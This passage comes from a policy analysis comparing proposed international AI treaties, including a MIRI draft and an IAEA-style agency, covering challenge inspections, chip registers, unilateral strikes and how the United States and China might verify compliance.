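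Under the MIRI draft, the United States would raise its concern with China and inform the director-general and the Council. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to explain. A data centre of this size could finish a banned run in about 28 hours, before the acknowledgement was due. But inspectors would not have to prove that a run had taken place, because having that many undeclared chips would itself be a violation, and China would need much longer to remove 10,000 chips than to delete a file.

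If the explanation did not satisfy Washington, it could ask for a challenge inspection, but China would have to vote for it. The draft sets no deadline for that vote. If China agreed, it would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, American officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site, which goes further than the chemical weapons treaty. Both governments would have to approve the inspection team.

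The draft borrows much from the chemical weapons treaty, but not its procedure for managed access in a challenge inspection. If the building were a military command centre with no AI chips, China would have no agreed way to cover its equipment while still letting inspectors look for racks of processors. China might refuse the inspection for that reason, so Washington could learn little from a refusal. The inspectors would report to the Council, but the draft does not require the Council to share their findings with other members.

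China could veto inspections and any finding that it had broken the agreement, but it could not veto an attack. Article XII lets a member act alone on "credible evidence" that another state is trying to build superintelligence. The member should normally try measures such as sanctions first, but it may then sabotage or bomb the suspected site. Members agree not to treat a necessary and proportionate attack as a provocation. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, and the United States could veto any criticism.

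MIRI's researchers argue that frightened governments would act in self-defence whatever a treaty said, and that written rules might limit abuse. This may be true of attacks on weak states. But China has nuclear weapons and is unlikely to respond calmly to an American air strike just because Article XII allowed it. In a dispute between the two powers, the clause would mostly give China another reason to hide its data centres.

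Under the text from If Anyone Builds It, the same questions and deadlines would apply, but China could not block the inspection alone. The United States, Britain and France could get the eight votes they needed by winning over five of the ten elected members. The text does not bar the accuser or the accused from voting. The agency's own officials would make the visit, and China could reject any of them by name. The article on challenge inspections does not specify what would happen if China rejected them all.

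An allied agency could not require China to answer its questions, because China would not be a member. It could compare its members' satellite images and share its conclusions with them. If a Chinese satellite photographed a suspicious building in Nevada, China would have no right to ask the agency about it.

On-chip checks would help only if the chips were on the agency's register. If China had moved 10,000 registered chips to the building and disconnected them, they would stop responding to the auditor's queries, and inspectors would find empty racks where the chips had been. But if the chips came from a Huawei production line and had never been registered, the agency would not know they existed. It would again have to rely on the photograph and someone with the authority to send inspectors.

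### With or without China

The allied agency cannot reassure China about American laboratories. Belfield expects international control to grow in stages, as it did at the IAEA, whose first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power plants. Most countries now belong to the IAEA. Allies could test inspection methods on one another, which would make the methods easier for China to judge later. But the Soviet Union belonged to the IAEA from the start, whereas an allied AI agency would have to persuade China to join after writing the rules without it, with advanced chips as the reward. China would probably see this arrangement as another form of export control, and the chips would be a weaker incentive as it made more of its own.

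An agency that included China would expose American secrets to it. MIRI's researchers accept this, along with the loss of the American lead in AI, as a drawback of their agreement. The ban would reduce the harm, since a stolen training method is worth less if nobody may use it on a large scale. But companies could keep running the powerful models they had already trained, so those models' weights would still be worth stealing, and the methods would regain their value if the agreement collapsed.

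At sensitive sites such as military data centres, the MIRI draft would allow fewer visits by foreigners and use more automatic monitoring. The draft acknowledges that other states might find this unfair. This arrangement would also give a government that wanted to cheat a reason to put its secret project on a military base.

The UN-style agency would protect secrets better, because it would tell other governments about a declared training run only if the run broke the treaty. But each rival would have to trust the agency's staff to recognise a violation and report it. The MIRI draft would require less trust in the staff because both powers would see all the evidence, but they would also see more of each other's secrets.

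### Chips and uranium

Belfield answers three criticisms of the comparison with the IAEA. One is that governments do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons. Belfield saw remarkable agreement in 2024 that advanced AI could threaten national security, and expected tests of new models to add evidence. This reply is now partly out of date, because the US government accepts that AI is dangerous but rejects global rules for it. Another criticism is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield answers that most assessments judge it remarkably successful, though North Korea's bomb and the closed sites in Iran show the limits of that success.

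The remaining criticism is that AI is software, so inspectors have nothing like uranium to measure. Belfield replies that training requires a lot of physical infrastructure. By 2030 the largest run could need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. The supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Each kind of export-controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies.

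This answer works well for chips but poorly for what people do with them. A bomb needs about as much uranium as it did decades ago, whereas MIRI's researchers estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, so its developer would not have to report the training run.

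For this reason the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training. Perhaps 5,000 people do technical research at the leading AI companies. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers from each other's countries and place auditors in some organisations. A researcher's own government could send an observer to the interview, but counter-intelligence officers would still worry, because an interview is a good opportunity to recruit an informant. The faster AI methods improve, the more an inspectorate would have to question people instead of counting machines, which would make its work more like spying.

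### Whether rivals need international staff

Washington and Moscow verified their missile treaties without international inspectors, and the United States and China could try the same. The MIRI draft largely accepts this argument, since it relies on American and Chinese officials to check each other. It also describes a possible route to the full agreement that begins with the two powers alone. After a joint declaration, they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, including data centre locations but not weights or algorithms. They would set up formal limits and a larger organisation only later.

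A bilateral arrangement between the United States and China would have trouble covering TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan. Taiwan would probably not admit Chinese officials, and Beijing would not want to rely on American officials' reports. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the non-proliferation treaty. MIRI's researchers suggest a similar arrangement for chips, and international inspectors would probably be easiest for both sides to accept.

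Who does the inspecting also matters to other countries. Under the MIRI draft, they would have to open their large data centres to monitoring but would have no vote on challenge inspections unless the United States and China gave them seats on the Council. The two powers could also amend the agreement without the other members' consent. Many governments that signed the Call for Control wanted an institution that would make them less dependent on Washington and Beijing, and they would have little reason to join this one unless the two powers made it harder to stay out.
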